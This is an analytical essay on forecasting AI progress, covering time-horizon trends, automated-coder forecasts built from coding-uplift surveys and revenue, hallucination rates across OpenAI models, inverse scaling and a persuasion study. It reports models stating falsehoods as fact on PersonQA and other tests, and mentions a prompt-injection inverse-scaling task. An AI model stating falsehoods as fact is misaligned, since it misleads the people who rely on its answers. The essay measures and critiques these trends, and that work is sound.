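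METR's shortest window, from 2024 onwards, includes the jump between the two lines. Fitting a single line to that window therefore counts part of a one-off gain as a faster rate, as happened with Anthropic's slope ratio. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, which both came after the jump, the horizon doubled every 113 days, compared with 89 days for the whole window. An estimate from two endpoints is weak, but 113 days (about 3.7 months) is close to the 3.6 months in the November reports.

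The three measures that sped up provide overlapping evidence. They score many of the same models, and Epoch AI took much of the data for the mathematics index from its own benchmark collection, which it also uses for the ECI. All three lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can therefore train models by trial and error. If the errors in n measures correlate at ρ, their average is as precise as that of n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent measures. Three measures with a correlation of 0.9 are therefore equivalent to 1.07 independent measures.

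WeirdML resembles the others least, and it showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their models for its restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect an acceleration. The WeirdML result is therefore weak evidence that the speed-up was narrow.

The November results are further evidence that a doubling time of 3.6 months for tasks with a checkable result may not carry over to work that depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

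*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* goes further and argues that growth is much slower on real work inside AI companies. It relies on OpenAI's internal research tasks, where the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that would take four to eight hours.

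Fitting METR's success curve to these percentages gives two very different rates. If the tasks in each group are placed at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon rose from about 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which would mean a doubling every 19 months. It rose more slowly because success improved more on the longer tasks, which made the curve shallower. The calculation is rough because both March horizons and the 80% horizon for October are shorter than the shortest tasks in the data, which take two hours. OpenAI's researchers may also have delegated harder work as the agents improved, which would hide some of the progress at either success rate.

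## Do coding speed-up and revenue follow capability?

Benchmark scores and time horizons both come from tests, but the AI Futures Project wants to forecast something outside them: the arrival of an *automated coder*, a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The group first estimated the arrival date from time horizons, but nobody knows which horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. Forecasters also disagree about how sharply the trend will bend upwards. In August 2026 the group therefore added two other methods, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

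### From coding uplift to a date

The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If the uplift is now U, its excess over one doubles every d months, and an automated coder requires an uplift of A, the wait in months is

d · log₂[(A − 1)/(U − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecast's three authors, puts U at 2, d at 5 months and A at 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May 2028.

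The group gives this method the most weight, mainly because its threshold is clearer than those of the other two. The forecast date also depends less on the threshold than it does for time horizons, which supports that choice. The group's full model puts the threshold at 32x instead of 20x, which delays the date by only three and a half months. For time horizons, forecasters have considered thresholds from one month to 125 years, which are 10.6 doublings apart, or three and a half years at four months per doubling.

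Uplift measures only what a company would lose without AI, but the definition also depends on what it would lose without programmers. If AI makes programmers 20 times as productive, they would produce a twentieth of the current output without it, so the company should prefer to keep the AI only if the AI could produce more than that by itself. A system that provided this uplift but got stuck without programmers would not meet the definition.

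The doubling time is the most doubtful of the three inputs. It comes from two surveys of Anthropic's staff, which gave an uplift of 1.25x for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4x for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Uplift minus one rose from 0.25 to 3 in seven months, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months.

The AI Futures Project thought this was too fast, because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term capability trend. It estimated when a model that good would have arrived on the old trend, which lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. The figures in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 give nearly the same result. They put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rises 13.6 points a year, which is about five months of extra progress. Adding that to the original seven months gives twelve, and a doubling time of 3.4 months. Kokotajlo then lengthened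 the doubling time to 5 months, partly in deference to his co-author Eli Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, who both think uplift is growing more slowly.

The first adjustment assumes that uplift follows the capability index. If staff also became faster because they had seven more months to learn the tools, part of the growth in uplift depended on time rather than capability, and moving the date of Mythos Preview would overcorrect. So the uplift method already assumes the relationship that a forecaster might hope to test with it.

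Small changes to either survey figure matter more than the adjustment:

| First uplift | Last uplift | Doublings | Doubling time over 7 months | With the capability adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25x | 4x | 3.6 | 2.0 months | 3.5 months |
| 1.5x | 4x | 2.6 | 2.7 months | 4.8 months |
| 1.25x | 2x | 2.0 | 3.5 months | 6.3 months |
| 1.5x | 2x | 1.0 | 7.0 months | 12.5 months |

With the values in the last row, the automated coder would arrive at the beginning of 2031 instead of in 2028. The first uplift matters so much because subtracting one from it leaves a small number. An engineer would hardly notice the difference between 1.25x and 1.5x, but it doubles that number from 0.25 to 0.5.

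### Who answered the surveys

A starting value of 1.5x has some basis in survey data. According to The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, the 132 engineers and researchers Anthropic surveyed in August 2025 reported a 50% productivity gain. They were using Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, so a larger survey found twice the gain (the speed-up minus one) a month earlier, with older models.

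The forecast relies on two surveys of Anthropic staff that differ in most other respects. The AI Futures Project notes that the 1.25x figure for Sonnet 4.5 is a median among staff selected because they were in the top 30 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The 4x figure for Mythos Preview is a geometric mean, and METR (2026) describes that survey as a poll of 130 people on Slack, the workplace chat service. Anthropic asked them to compare the model with having no AI assistance.

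The choice of average alone can make a large difference to the reported uplift. If three people report uplifts of 1x, 2x and 32x, the median is 2x and the geometric mean is 4x. In Anthropic's survey of 16 staff about Claude Opus 4.6, answers ranged from 1.3x to 8x, with a median of 2x and an arithmetic mean of 2.5x. After subtracting the 1x that represents no speed-up, the mean is 50% larger than the median (1.5 compared with 1).

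But the change of average can't explain all of the growth. The median rose from 1.25x for Sonnet 4.5 to 2x for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. The gain above 1x therefore doubled twice in a little over four months, about as fast as the original estimate. The respondents may still have differed, and a median of 16 answers is not very precise.

Asking the same people about two dates avoids changes in respondents and wording, but it relies on their memory. METR did this in an early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, which implies that the gain from AI doubled in about seven months. The median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times, which would lengthen the doubling time to more than 20 months. According to The AI Report, the 50% gain at Anthropic was two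 to three times the gain of a year earlier, or one doubling every 8 to 12 months. All these doubling times are longer than Kokotajlo's five months. But the estimates mostly cover the period before Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, so they don't exclude a recent acceleration.

The AI Futures Project accepts that Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the uplift, but says that this affects the growth rate only if the bias has been increasing. That is true if people exaggerate the gain itself by a constant factor. If they instead overstate the whole uplift by a constant 20%, the true values are 1.04x and 3.3x, and the doubling time falls from 2 months to 1.2, so a constant bias could make growth look slower than it was. A bias that grew between the surveys would make growth look faster, and seems quite possible because the respondents, the average used and probably the wording all changed.

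Kokotajlo's figures are consistent only if the exaggeration was large and roughly proportional to the true gain. If uplift was 2x in August 2026 and the gain above 1x had doubled every five months, uplift was about 1.6x in April, when staff reported 4x. The reported gain was then about five times the true one. The same ratio would turn the earlier 1.25x into 1.05x. This is not absurd, given that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15% to 20%, up from about 5% six months before. His figures describe a broader quantity than coding uplift, but they imply a doubling time of three to four months.

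### What 4x could mean

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt questions the 4x figure and distinguishes several quantities that people call uplift. One is how much slower last week's work would have been without AI. Another, which he calls *serial labor acceleration*, is how much faster every employee would have to do everything, including meetings and thinking, for the company to be equally well off without AI. A third is how many times larger the staff would have to be. Doubling everyone's speed is worth more than doubling the staff, because twice as many people have to coordinate and can't always divide the work.

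An engineer's speed-up from AI can be much larger than the increase in her output. Suppose that in a 40-hour week she spends 20 hours on her main project, doing what would have taken 30 hours without AI. She spends the other 20 hours building charts and small tools that would have taken 130 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 160 hours without AI, so the speed-up is 4x. But she would never have spent 130 hours on those charts and tools. If they are worth as much to the project as 30 hours of her old work, she has produced 60 hours' worth of work in 40 hours, so her output is only 1.5 times what it was.

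Real engineers take on this kind of extra work. According to the AI Report, 27% of the Claude-assisted work in Anthropic's August 2025 survey was work that staff would not otherwise have done. In METR's survey, the median speed-up was 3x, while three questions about the value of the work gave medians from 1.4x to 2x. Speed therefore rose by 200% and value by 40% to 100%, so the gain in speed was two to five times the gain in value. An automated coder has to replace valuable work, so a forecaster who starts from a speed-up will predict its arrival too early.

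Greenblatt's best guess for Mythos Preview was a serial labor acceleration of about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. He expected well-informed Anthropic employees to give a figure closer to 1.5x than 4x. If he came to believe the figure was 4x, he would move his median date for an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3 years away. He has separately guessed 1.3x for Opus 4.5. Together, his two guesses imply a doubling time of five months, the same as Kokotajlo's. This agreement is not independent support, because Kokotajlo partly deferred to Greenblatt.

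Redwood Research also complained that Anthropic had published almost nothing about the survey, including what it asked people and how long they spent answering. Anthropic later added some details in the Opus 4.7 system card. From the start, Anthropic had taken the 4x figure seriously and called it consistent with its own experience, but thought that the gain raised the pace of progress by much less than 4x. In a separate survey of 18 staff, one person thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic suspected that the count would fall after discussing the question with respondents, as it had for the previous model.

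### What controlled studies found

In early 2025, METR ran a controlled study that avoided the problem of self-assessment by timing 16 developers with and without AI. Experienced developers working on familiar code took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them faster (Dubach, *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*). According to METR, they misjudged the effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average.

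Taking 19% longer is an uplift of 0.84x, which the exponential model can't describe because uplift minus one is negative. The study tested older models than either Anthropic survey did, and on code the developers knew well, where AI helps least. It is better evidence about how well people judge their own speed than about AI in 2026.

METR's later study, which produced the estimates of 1.04x to 1.2x, had a different problem, because it lost the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Many developers had become so used to AI that they no longer wanted to do half of their work without it, even for $50 an hour. METR (2026) also reports in its February update that 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI.

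If developers keep back the tasks on which AI helps most, a study could miss most of the speed-up. Suppose a developer has work that would take 100 hours without AI. She submits 60 hours of tasks on which AI gives a speed-up of 1.1x, and keeps back 40 hours on which it gives 3x. The study would find 1.1x. With AI, all the work would take her 67.9 hours, so her actual speed-up is nearly 1.5x. Kokotajlo is right to treat 1.04x as a lower bound, and the bias probably grows as the tools improve.

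METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) has the opposite bias. It estimated how long seven METR staff would have taken to do their January 2026 Claude Code work without the tool, and found time savings of 1.5x to 13x. It covers only tasks for which the staff chose to use AI, so it treats the result as a soft upper bound on the true uplift.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed answered its survey, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to respond. METR examined seven respondents who had each given at least two value estimates of 10x or more. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew the result of the early-2025 trial.

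The plausible range of uplift for early 2026 is roughly 1.2x to 2x, and Greenblatt's 1.55x is near the middle for a broad measure of labour productivity. Kokotajlo's 2x for August is therefore reasonable. But with his other inputs unchanged, his forecast for the automated coder would be autumn 2027 if current uplift were 4x and spring 2030 if it were 1.04x. No study has measured uplift twice by the same controlled method, so estimates of its growth rate rely on the surveys and on people's impressions.

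### Tenfold revenue for every 15 points

Revenue has the advantage that companies count it. The AI Futures Project found that it had grown tenfold for every 15 points of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the index itself is rising by about 15 points a year. Writing R for revenue, C for the index and t for time in years, these two facts are

log₁₀ R = a + C/15

C = C₀ + 15t

Substituting the second equation into the first gives log₁₀ R = (a + C₀/15) + t, which no longer contains the index. Revenue therefore grows tenfold each year.

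Anything else that rose steadily over the same period would fit the revenue figures just as well. If the company had hired 200 salespeople every year, its revenue would have grown tenfold for every 200 it hired. The same goes for the number of businesses that have tried an AI product, the computing power available to serve them (on a logarithmic scale), or the date. As long as all of these rise together, a forecaster can't determine which of them affects revenue, however accurate the revenue figures are.

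Steady growth also makes it unimportant whether a short forecast is based on capability or the calendar, since both give the same revenue. The forecasts differ only if something departs from its trend. Suppose the capability index slows to 7.5 points a year. Revenue will then grow by a factor of 3.2 over the next year if it follows capability, but still tenfold if it depends on growing familiarity with AI.

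A lag would make the difference harder to see. If customers take six months to respond to a better model, revenue will grow at the old rate for the first six months and by a factor of 5.6 over the whole year. A forecaster would have to wait well beyond the likely lag before drawing a conclusion.

The cause of the slowdown matters too. A shortage of data centres, which the AI Futures Project wants its revenue method to reflect, would hold back both training new models and serving customers, so capability and revenue would slow together whether or not one depended on the other. A more informative case would be a company whose models stopped improving while its capacity to serve customers kept growing, or one that gained much more capacity without a new model.

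A jump in capability could also be informative. For example, the 6.6-point gain from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 was 4.1 points more than the usual rate would give over two months. If revenue responded immediately at the published rate, and Anthropic's index had the same scale as the public one, the jump should have brought in about 1.9 times as much revenue as the trend alone. Mythos Preview would be a poor test because Anthropic restricted it to selected partners, so most customers could not buy it.

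Comparing companies at a single date removes the trend. The AI Futures Project cites an analysis that puts Chinese developers about seven months behind on the public index, or roughly 9 points. If revenue depended only on capability, the leading Chinese developer would earn about a quarter as much as the leading American one. A much larger gap would have to have other causes, such as prices, access to chips or customers' trust.

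The group warns that revenue might not grow exponentially with capability, even if the other causes of revenue growth stayed constant. Anthropic's revenue has grown tenfold a year for several years, but the group expects this to slow soon and, rather than relying on the fitted figure alone, uses a current growth rate of 5 to 7 times a year. If capability rises 15 points a year, each tenfold increase in revenue would correspond to 18 to 21 points instead of 15, and would take 14 to 17 months instead of 12.

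That adjustment is sensible, since no company can grow tenfold a year for long. It also means the forecast date depends on the authors' expectations about revenue growth and their guess about how much revenue an automated coder would bring, at least as much as on the correlation.

### Three methods, one forecaster

Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave "basically the same answer, independently". He chose the parameters for each method without working out the dates in his head, and the group calculated the results. He took the agreement between the results as some reason for more confidence.

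If the methods were independent, their agreement would be hard to dismiss as chance. Suppose each could have given any date within a three-year period with equal probability. The chance that all three dates would fall within six months of one another is 3/6² − 2/6³, or about 7%. The methods do use different kinds of data. A mistake in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people would affect the time-horizon date but not Anthropic's revenue, and staff exaggerating their productivity would affect neither.

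Much of the rest overlaps because all three methods run through the same AI Futures Project model. Each method only sets how much *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better software) an automated coder needs. The model then converts that amount into a date, using the same assumptions about the growth of computing power and research. Brendan Halstead, one of the authors, notes that the input series are rough and that nobody has updated them since December. If data centres grow more slowly than assumed, all three dates will be too early.

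The capability index also links these measures. The revenue method uses it directly, the uplift method uses Anthropic's version to correct the doubling time, and time horizons have risen along with it. But quantities that all rise over time are likely to correlate even if none of them drives another.

The parameters also matter, since Kokotajlo's plausible inputs to the uplift method alone can give any date from 2027 to 2030. A forecaster who already expects an automated coder in 2028 may choose values that give that date, even without doing the calculation, because a doubling time of five months feels about right and two feels too fast. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results. Lifland did look at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his parameters for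 it.

The overlap makes averaging the methods less useful. Suppose each method has a typical error of 18 months. Averaging three methods would reduce this to 10.4 months if their errors were independent, but only to 16.1 months if the errors had a correlation of 0.7. The 0.7 is only an illustration, but a high correlation seems likely with one model and one person setting the parameters.

Kokotajlo became slightly more confident and moved his date only one month earlier. That shift came from a fourth comparison, with the group's earlier scenario *AI 2027*. If events move at 75% of the scenario's speed, an automated coder arrives in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60%. He found this convergence interesting too, but the group had also chosen which measures to include and how to combine them.

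His co-authors adjusted in the other direction. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the group's previous model, which gave a median of December 2028 for a similar milestone, and he thinks his later date of 2030 now looks closer to the truth. Halstead lowered the model's 70% probability of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. These adjustments seem more appropriate than extra confidence, because the methods share a model and could agree even if it were wrong.

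### When AI leads a quarter of the research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Yet that same month the company saw no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

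The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. If Claude took over 26% of the work and supervising it took no time, researchers could do the remaining 74% in 74% of the time. That is a labour speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35x. In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt models the pace of progress as

pace = ⅔ · L^0.55 + ⅓

where L is the speed-up of labour. The exponent is below one because research also needs computing power for experiments, and the final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. With L at 1.35, the pace rises by only 12%. Doubling it requires an L of 5.3, which by the same reasoning means that Claude would have to take over 81% of the work.

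Greenblatt considers values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the exponent, and for a labour speed-up of 4x these give a pace from 1.3 to 2.1. The calculation leaves out Claude's help with work that people lead, and that help probably matters a good deal.

METR later estimated that Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, which allows a rough check. If AI accounted for half of that acceleration, Greenblatt's formula implies a labour speed-up of about 2.6x. His guess of 1.55x for April, with the gain doubling every five months, would have reached 2.3x by October. The two figures are compatible, but the inputs are too rough for the agreement to count as confirmation.

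The share of work that Claude leads is also a poor quantity to extrapolate. It grew from 1% to 26% in six months, doubling every five and a half weeks, and at that rate it would pass 100% within another eleven weeks. The last few per cent may be the hardest to hand over, and work that AI can't do will slow the rest.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat in 2026. The company's figures through October only partly support this, because success rates rose sharply while the 80% time horizon hardly rose. In October, the success rate on tasks of two to four hours was 46%. At that rate, researchers can delegate many more tasks than before, but they still have to check every result and redo more than half of the work.

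## Trends that reversed when more models arrived

Later models can reverse a trend as well as change how steep it is. In April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models on the same day, o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Both *hallucinated* (stated falsehoods as fact) more often than the older o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of publicly available facts about people. TechCrunch reported this first, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. Other outlets generalized about smarter models, as in TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting smarter, but its hallucinations are spiraling*.

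### Three rates from one system card

In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) gave hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. The models answered 47%, 59% and 36% of the questions correctly.

Three unrelated values fall into any given order one time in six. The rise reported in the headlines was more likely to occur by chance. Two of the models shared a release date, so o1 only had to have the lowest rate of the three, which would happen by chance one time in three. Fisher's interval can't be calculated for only three points, and r would have to exceed 0.99 to be statistically significant.

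The three hallucination rates don't rise steadily with capability either. METR's time horizon in the same card was about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 for o4-mini, yet o3 hallucinated less. If we measure capability by PersonQA accuracy, the correlation between capability and hallucination rate is −0.45.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, reasoning that smaller models know less and hallucinate more. It explained o3's result by saying that the model makes more claims overall, and so gets more right and more wrong. The figures fit this explanation. If the rates of correct and wrong answers are both shares of all the questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Correct answers rose by 12 percentage points from o1 to o3 and wrong ones by 17, so on balance the extra answers were wrong more often than right. OpenAI added that the cause needed more research.

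The programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the change deserved dozens of headlines. He also noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details of PersonQA. Without knowing the number of questions, outsiders can't calculate the sampling error of any of these rates.

### The models left out of the comparison

OpenAI had already published PersonQA results for several other models in the o1 card (OpenAI, 2024) and the o3-mini card (OpenAI, 2025). It tested o4-mini again for the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

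| Published | Model | Correct | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | GPT-4o | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| December 2024 | o1-preview | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| December 2024 | o1-mini | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| December 2024 | o1 | 55% | 20% | 25% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 22% | 15% | 63% |
| April 2025 | o1, measured again | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| April 2025 | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
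| August 2025 | o4-mini, measured again | 36% | 36% | 28% |

OpenAI's December 2024 results showed the opposite trend, with o1 and o1-preview hallucinating less than GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model. In January 2025, o3-mini had a lower rate still. An analyst writing then could have concluded that better reasoning reduces hallucination, and could have cited more models than the press did in April for the opposite claim. Across all six reasoning models, using the first published figure for each, the correlation between accuracy and hallucination rate is 0.08.

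The result for o3-mini also shows that small size can't fully explain o4-mini's high rate. Compared with o4-mini, o3-mini answered fewer questions correctly but gave less than a third as many wrong answers, because it left most questions unanswered.

The rates changed even for a single model. Between April and August, o4-mini's fell from 48% to 36% with no change in accuracy. OpenAI warns in its system cards that comparison figures come from the latest version of each model and "may vary slightly" from those at launch. A 12-point change is large compared with the 17-point difference between o1 and o3 that made the news.

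### GPT-5 and the models of 2026

On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the hallucination rate of OpenAI's reasoning models without web access rose from o1 to o3, then fell below o1's with GPT-5. OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 reported rates of 44% for o1 and 51% for o3. The *GPT-5 System Card*, published that August, reported 46% for o3 and 40% for GPT-5's reasoning model. However, o3's two measurements differ by 5 points, nearly as much as the 6-point gap between o3 and GPT-5 in the August card.

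The small models changed much more. GPT-5's small reasoning model answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, compared with 24% and 75% for o4-mini. Its error rate was lower because it left about half of the questions unanswered, whereas o4-mini attempted nearly all of them.

FActScore, in which models write biographies of notable people, is closer to PersonQA in subject. Its error rate is the share of individual claims that are wrong, so it isn't comparable with the PersonQA figures. OpenAI used o3 to check the claims. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, the rate is 24.2% for o3, 3.7% for GPT-5's reasoning model and 5.6% for GPT-4o. So o3 was worse than an older model that doesn't reason at length, which supports the press reports about o3 itself, but the next reasoning model was better than both.

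Search tools change these hallucination rates more than most new models do. In July 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 with browsing hallucinated on only 4.6% of SimpleQA questions, about a tenth of its rate without browsing. Tools can also change which model has the lower error rate. Without browsing, o4-mini made errors in 37.7% of its claims on FActScore, more than o3. With browsing, it made slightly fewer than o3, at 5.1% against 5.7% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. A forecaster who compared o3 without search to GPT-5 with it would credit the new model with an improvement that came mostly from the tool. OpenAI avoids this by testing both models under the same conditions, and GPT-5 makes fewer errors with or without browsing.

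The upward trend in hallucination rates reversed after o3, on the nearest comparable tests. OpenAI says reducing hallucinations was one of its focuses in training GPT-5. The hallucination rate seems to depend a good deal on such choices, which a developer can change with each release.

The 2026 models don't establish a steady decline in hallucinations. OpenAI kept changing what it published. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) has no hallucination results among its baseline safety tests, while for GPT-5.5, OpenAI used conversations in which users had flagged false statements. In that test, thezvi's *GPT 5.5* reports, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. Karozieminski points out that whole answers were only 3% less likely to contain a mistake, because each answer contained more claims.

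These two figures are compatible. If an answer makes 10 claims, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. If the error rate per claim falls by 23%, to 3.85%, but the answer now makes 12 or 13 claims, the chance of at least one mistake is still about 39%. Whether the model hallucinates less therefore depends on whether errors are measured per claim or per answer.

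Results were worse on AA-Omniscience, an independent test that rewards factual recall and penalises wrong answers. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, at 57%, but a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5's two figures add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate can't be a share of all questions. It evidently covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to those instead of declining. By that definition, the April 2025 PersonQA rates become 30% for o1, 80% for o3 and 75% for o4-mini, which makes o3 the worst of the three. GPT-5.5's results show that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower hallucination rate.

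### Tasks on which larger models did worse

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find tasks on which language models do worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes 11 datasets of such tasks. The original tests covered models from several developers, with up to 280 billion parameters.

In one task, *hindsight neglect*, a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90% chance of winning $10 and a 10% chance of losing $20 has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20, or $7, so taking it was right even if the bettor lost. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the prompt first gives several solved examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost. The model then has to judge a good bet that lost or a bad bet that won. A model that has learned the simpler rule, "winning bets were good bets", will get every such question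 wrong.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues tested the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times the training compute of any model in the original tests. They found that as model size increased, performance fell and then rose again on six tasks, kept falling on four, and rose throughout on one. Only one PaLM model had more than 280 billion parameters, so each of the six upturns depended heavily on a single model. GPT-4 later provided further evidence for the upturn on hindsight neglect, where it also reversed the trend.

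A simple model shows how a real decline can turn into a rise. Suppose that on a yes-or-no task a model follows the misleading rule on a share d of the questions, does the intended task on a share c, and guesses on the rest. When the rule always gives the wrong answer,

accuracy = c + ½(1 − c − d)

A small model that can only guess scores 50%. A medium model applies a misleading rule, which gives the wrong answer, to 60% of questions. It calculates the expected value on 10% and guesses on the rest, so it scores 25%. A large model applies the rule to 10% of questions, calculates the expected value on 80%, and guesses on the rest, so it scores 85%. A straight line through the first two scores would predict 0% for a third model one step further on. The decline from small to medium was real, and the same learning process caused both the decline and the later rise.

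The trends depended on the prompt as well as on model size. Wei and colleagues found that including a single worked demonstration in the prompt made all the inverse trends U-shaped or flat. Performance can also improve with size and then get worse, as McKenzie and colleagues found on a task involving *prompt injection*, in which the text a model has to process contains instructions it should ignore.

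Inverse scaling still occurs in more recent models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) tested models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and identified 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse. These were 4% to 11% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. Some of the gap probably comes from selection, since picking the problems on which small models did best also picks up results that favored them by chance. The pattern also recurs within separate model families, which is better evidence, though it rests on the same selected problems.

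*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) later reported a similar effect with reasoning time. On its tasks, models become less accurate as they reason for longer. This gives some support to the worry behind the 2025 headlines, but the tasks were designed to produce the effect, so they can't show how common it is in ordinary use.

### Where the extra models fall

PersonQA and inverse scaling are different kinds of failure, as the positions of the models that broke each trend help to show. OpenAI had released o3-mini between o1 and o3, and adding it to the press's comparison breaks the steady rise in hallucination over time, without any model from beyond the original range. So although o3 did hallucinate more than o1, there is little reason to think that better reasoning and hallucination were ever linked in the general way the headlines suggested.

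The inverse scaling trends appeared in several developers' models within the original range of sizes, but six of them reversed only when a much larger model arrived. A forecaster in 2022 could have used these trends to predict how another model of 100 billion parameters would do, but not one of 540 billion. More models below 280 billion parameters would have made the fitted line more precise without revealing the reversal.

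Knowing why the trend occurred would have been more useful. If larger models do worse because they have learned a misleading shortcut, they should improve once they can do the harder task, though we can't tell from this at what size. McKenzie and colleagues give another cause: models repeat common phrases from their training data even when told to change them. Larger models memorise more, so there is less reason to expect a trend with this cause to reverse.

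Some trends continued when new models arrived. Performance on four tasks was still getting worse at 540 billion parameters, which was a harder test of the trend than any of the PersonQA comparisons. The link between a model's size and its stored knowledge has also continued. In OpenAI's cards from December 2024 to August 2025, every small model answered fewer factual questions correctly than its larger counterpart. GPT-4o scored 50% on PersonQA and GPT-4o-mini 28%, and the two open-weight gpt-oss models scored 30% and 16%. On SimpleQA, GPT-5's three reasoning models scored 55%, 22% and 11%, from largest to smallest.

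OpenAI also claimed that smaller models hallucinate more, but this claim held up less well. OpenAI repeated it in August 2025 to explain the gpt-oss results. In the GPT-5 system card, published the same month, the small reasoning model hallucinated on 26% of SimpleQA questions and the large one on 40%.

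## Studies designed to isolate a cause

Comparing more released models can expose a false trend, but it can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of its age and later training, because developers usually change all three at once. Researchers can separate some of these causes by training the models themselves or by randomly assigning people to use different models.

### Different sizes, same further training

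*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are better at changing political opinions. Its three experiments randomly assigned 76,977 UK adults either to talk with one of several models that tried to persuade them or to a control group that had no such conversation. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the session.

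The comparison of sizes covers 17 models. Ten were open models from the Qwen and Llama families, and Hackenburg and colleagues gave all ten the same further training (*post-training*) on 100,000 example conversations. The largest had originally taken about 5,000 times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The other seven, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, kept their developers' post-training. That training differs between companies, and outsiders know little about it.

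Among the ten models with identical post-training, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of 1.83 points in persuasiveness. Among the other seven, the gain was only 0.32 points, and its uncertainty interval included zero. A forecaster who looked only at those seven finished products would have found little sign that scale matters, so differences in training can hide a real effect as well as create a false one.

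The seven models would have given a less precise slope anyway, because there were fewer of them and their training compute spanned a factor of only about 360. But Hackenburg and colleagues compared the two slopes directly and found a gap of 1.41 points, with a 95% interval from 0.13 to 2.76.

| Change | Gain in persuasiveness (points) | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute, identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
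| Ten times the compute, developers' post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | p < 0.001 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.32 | p < 0.001 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, developers' models | 0.63 | p = 0.003 |
| Prompt asking for facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Information about the person | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

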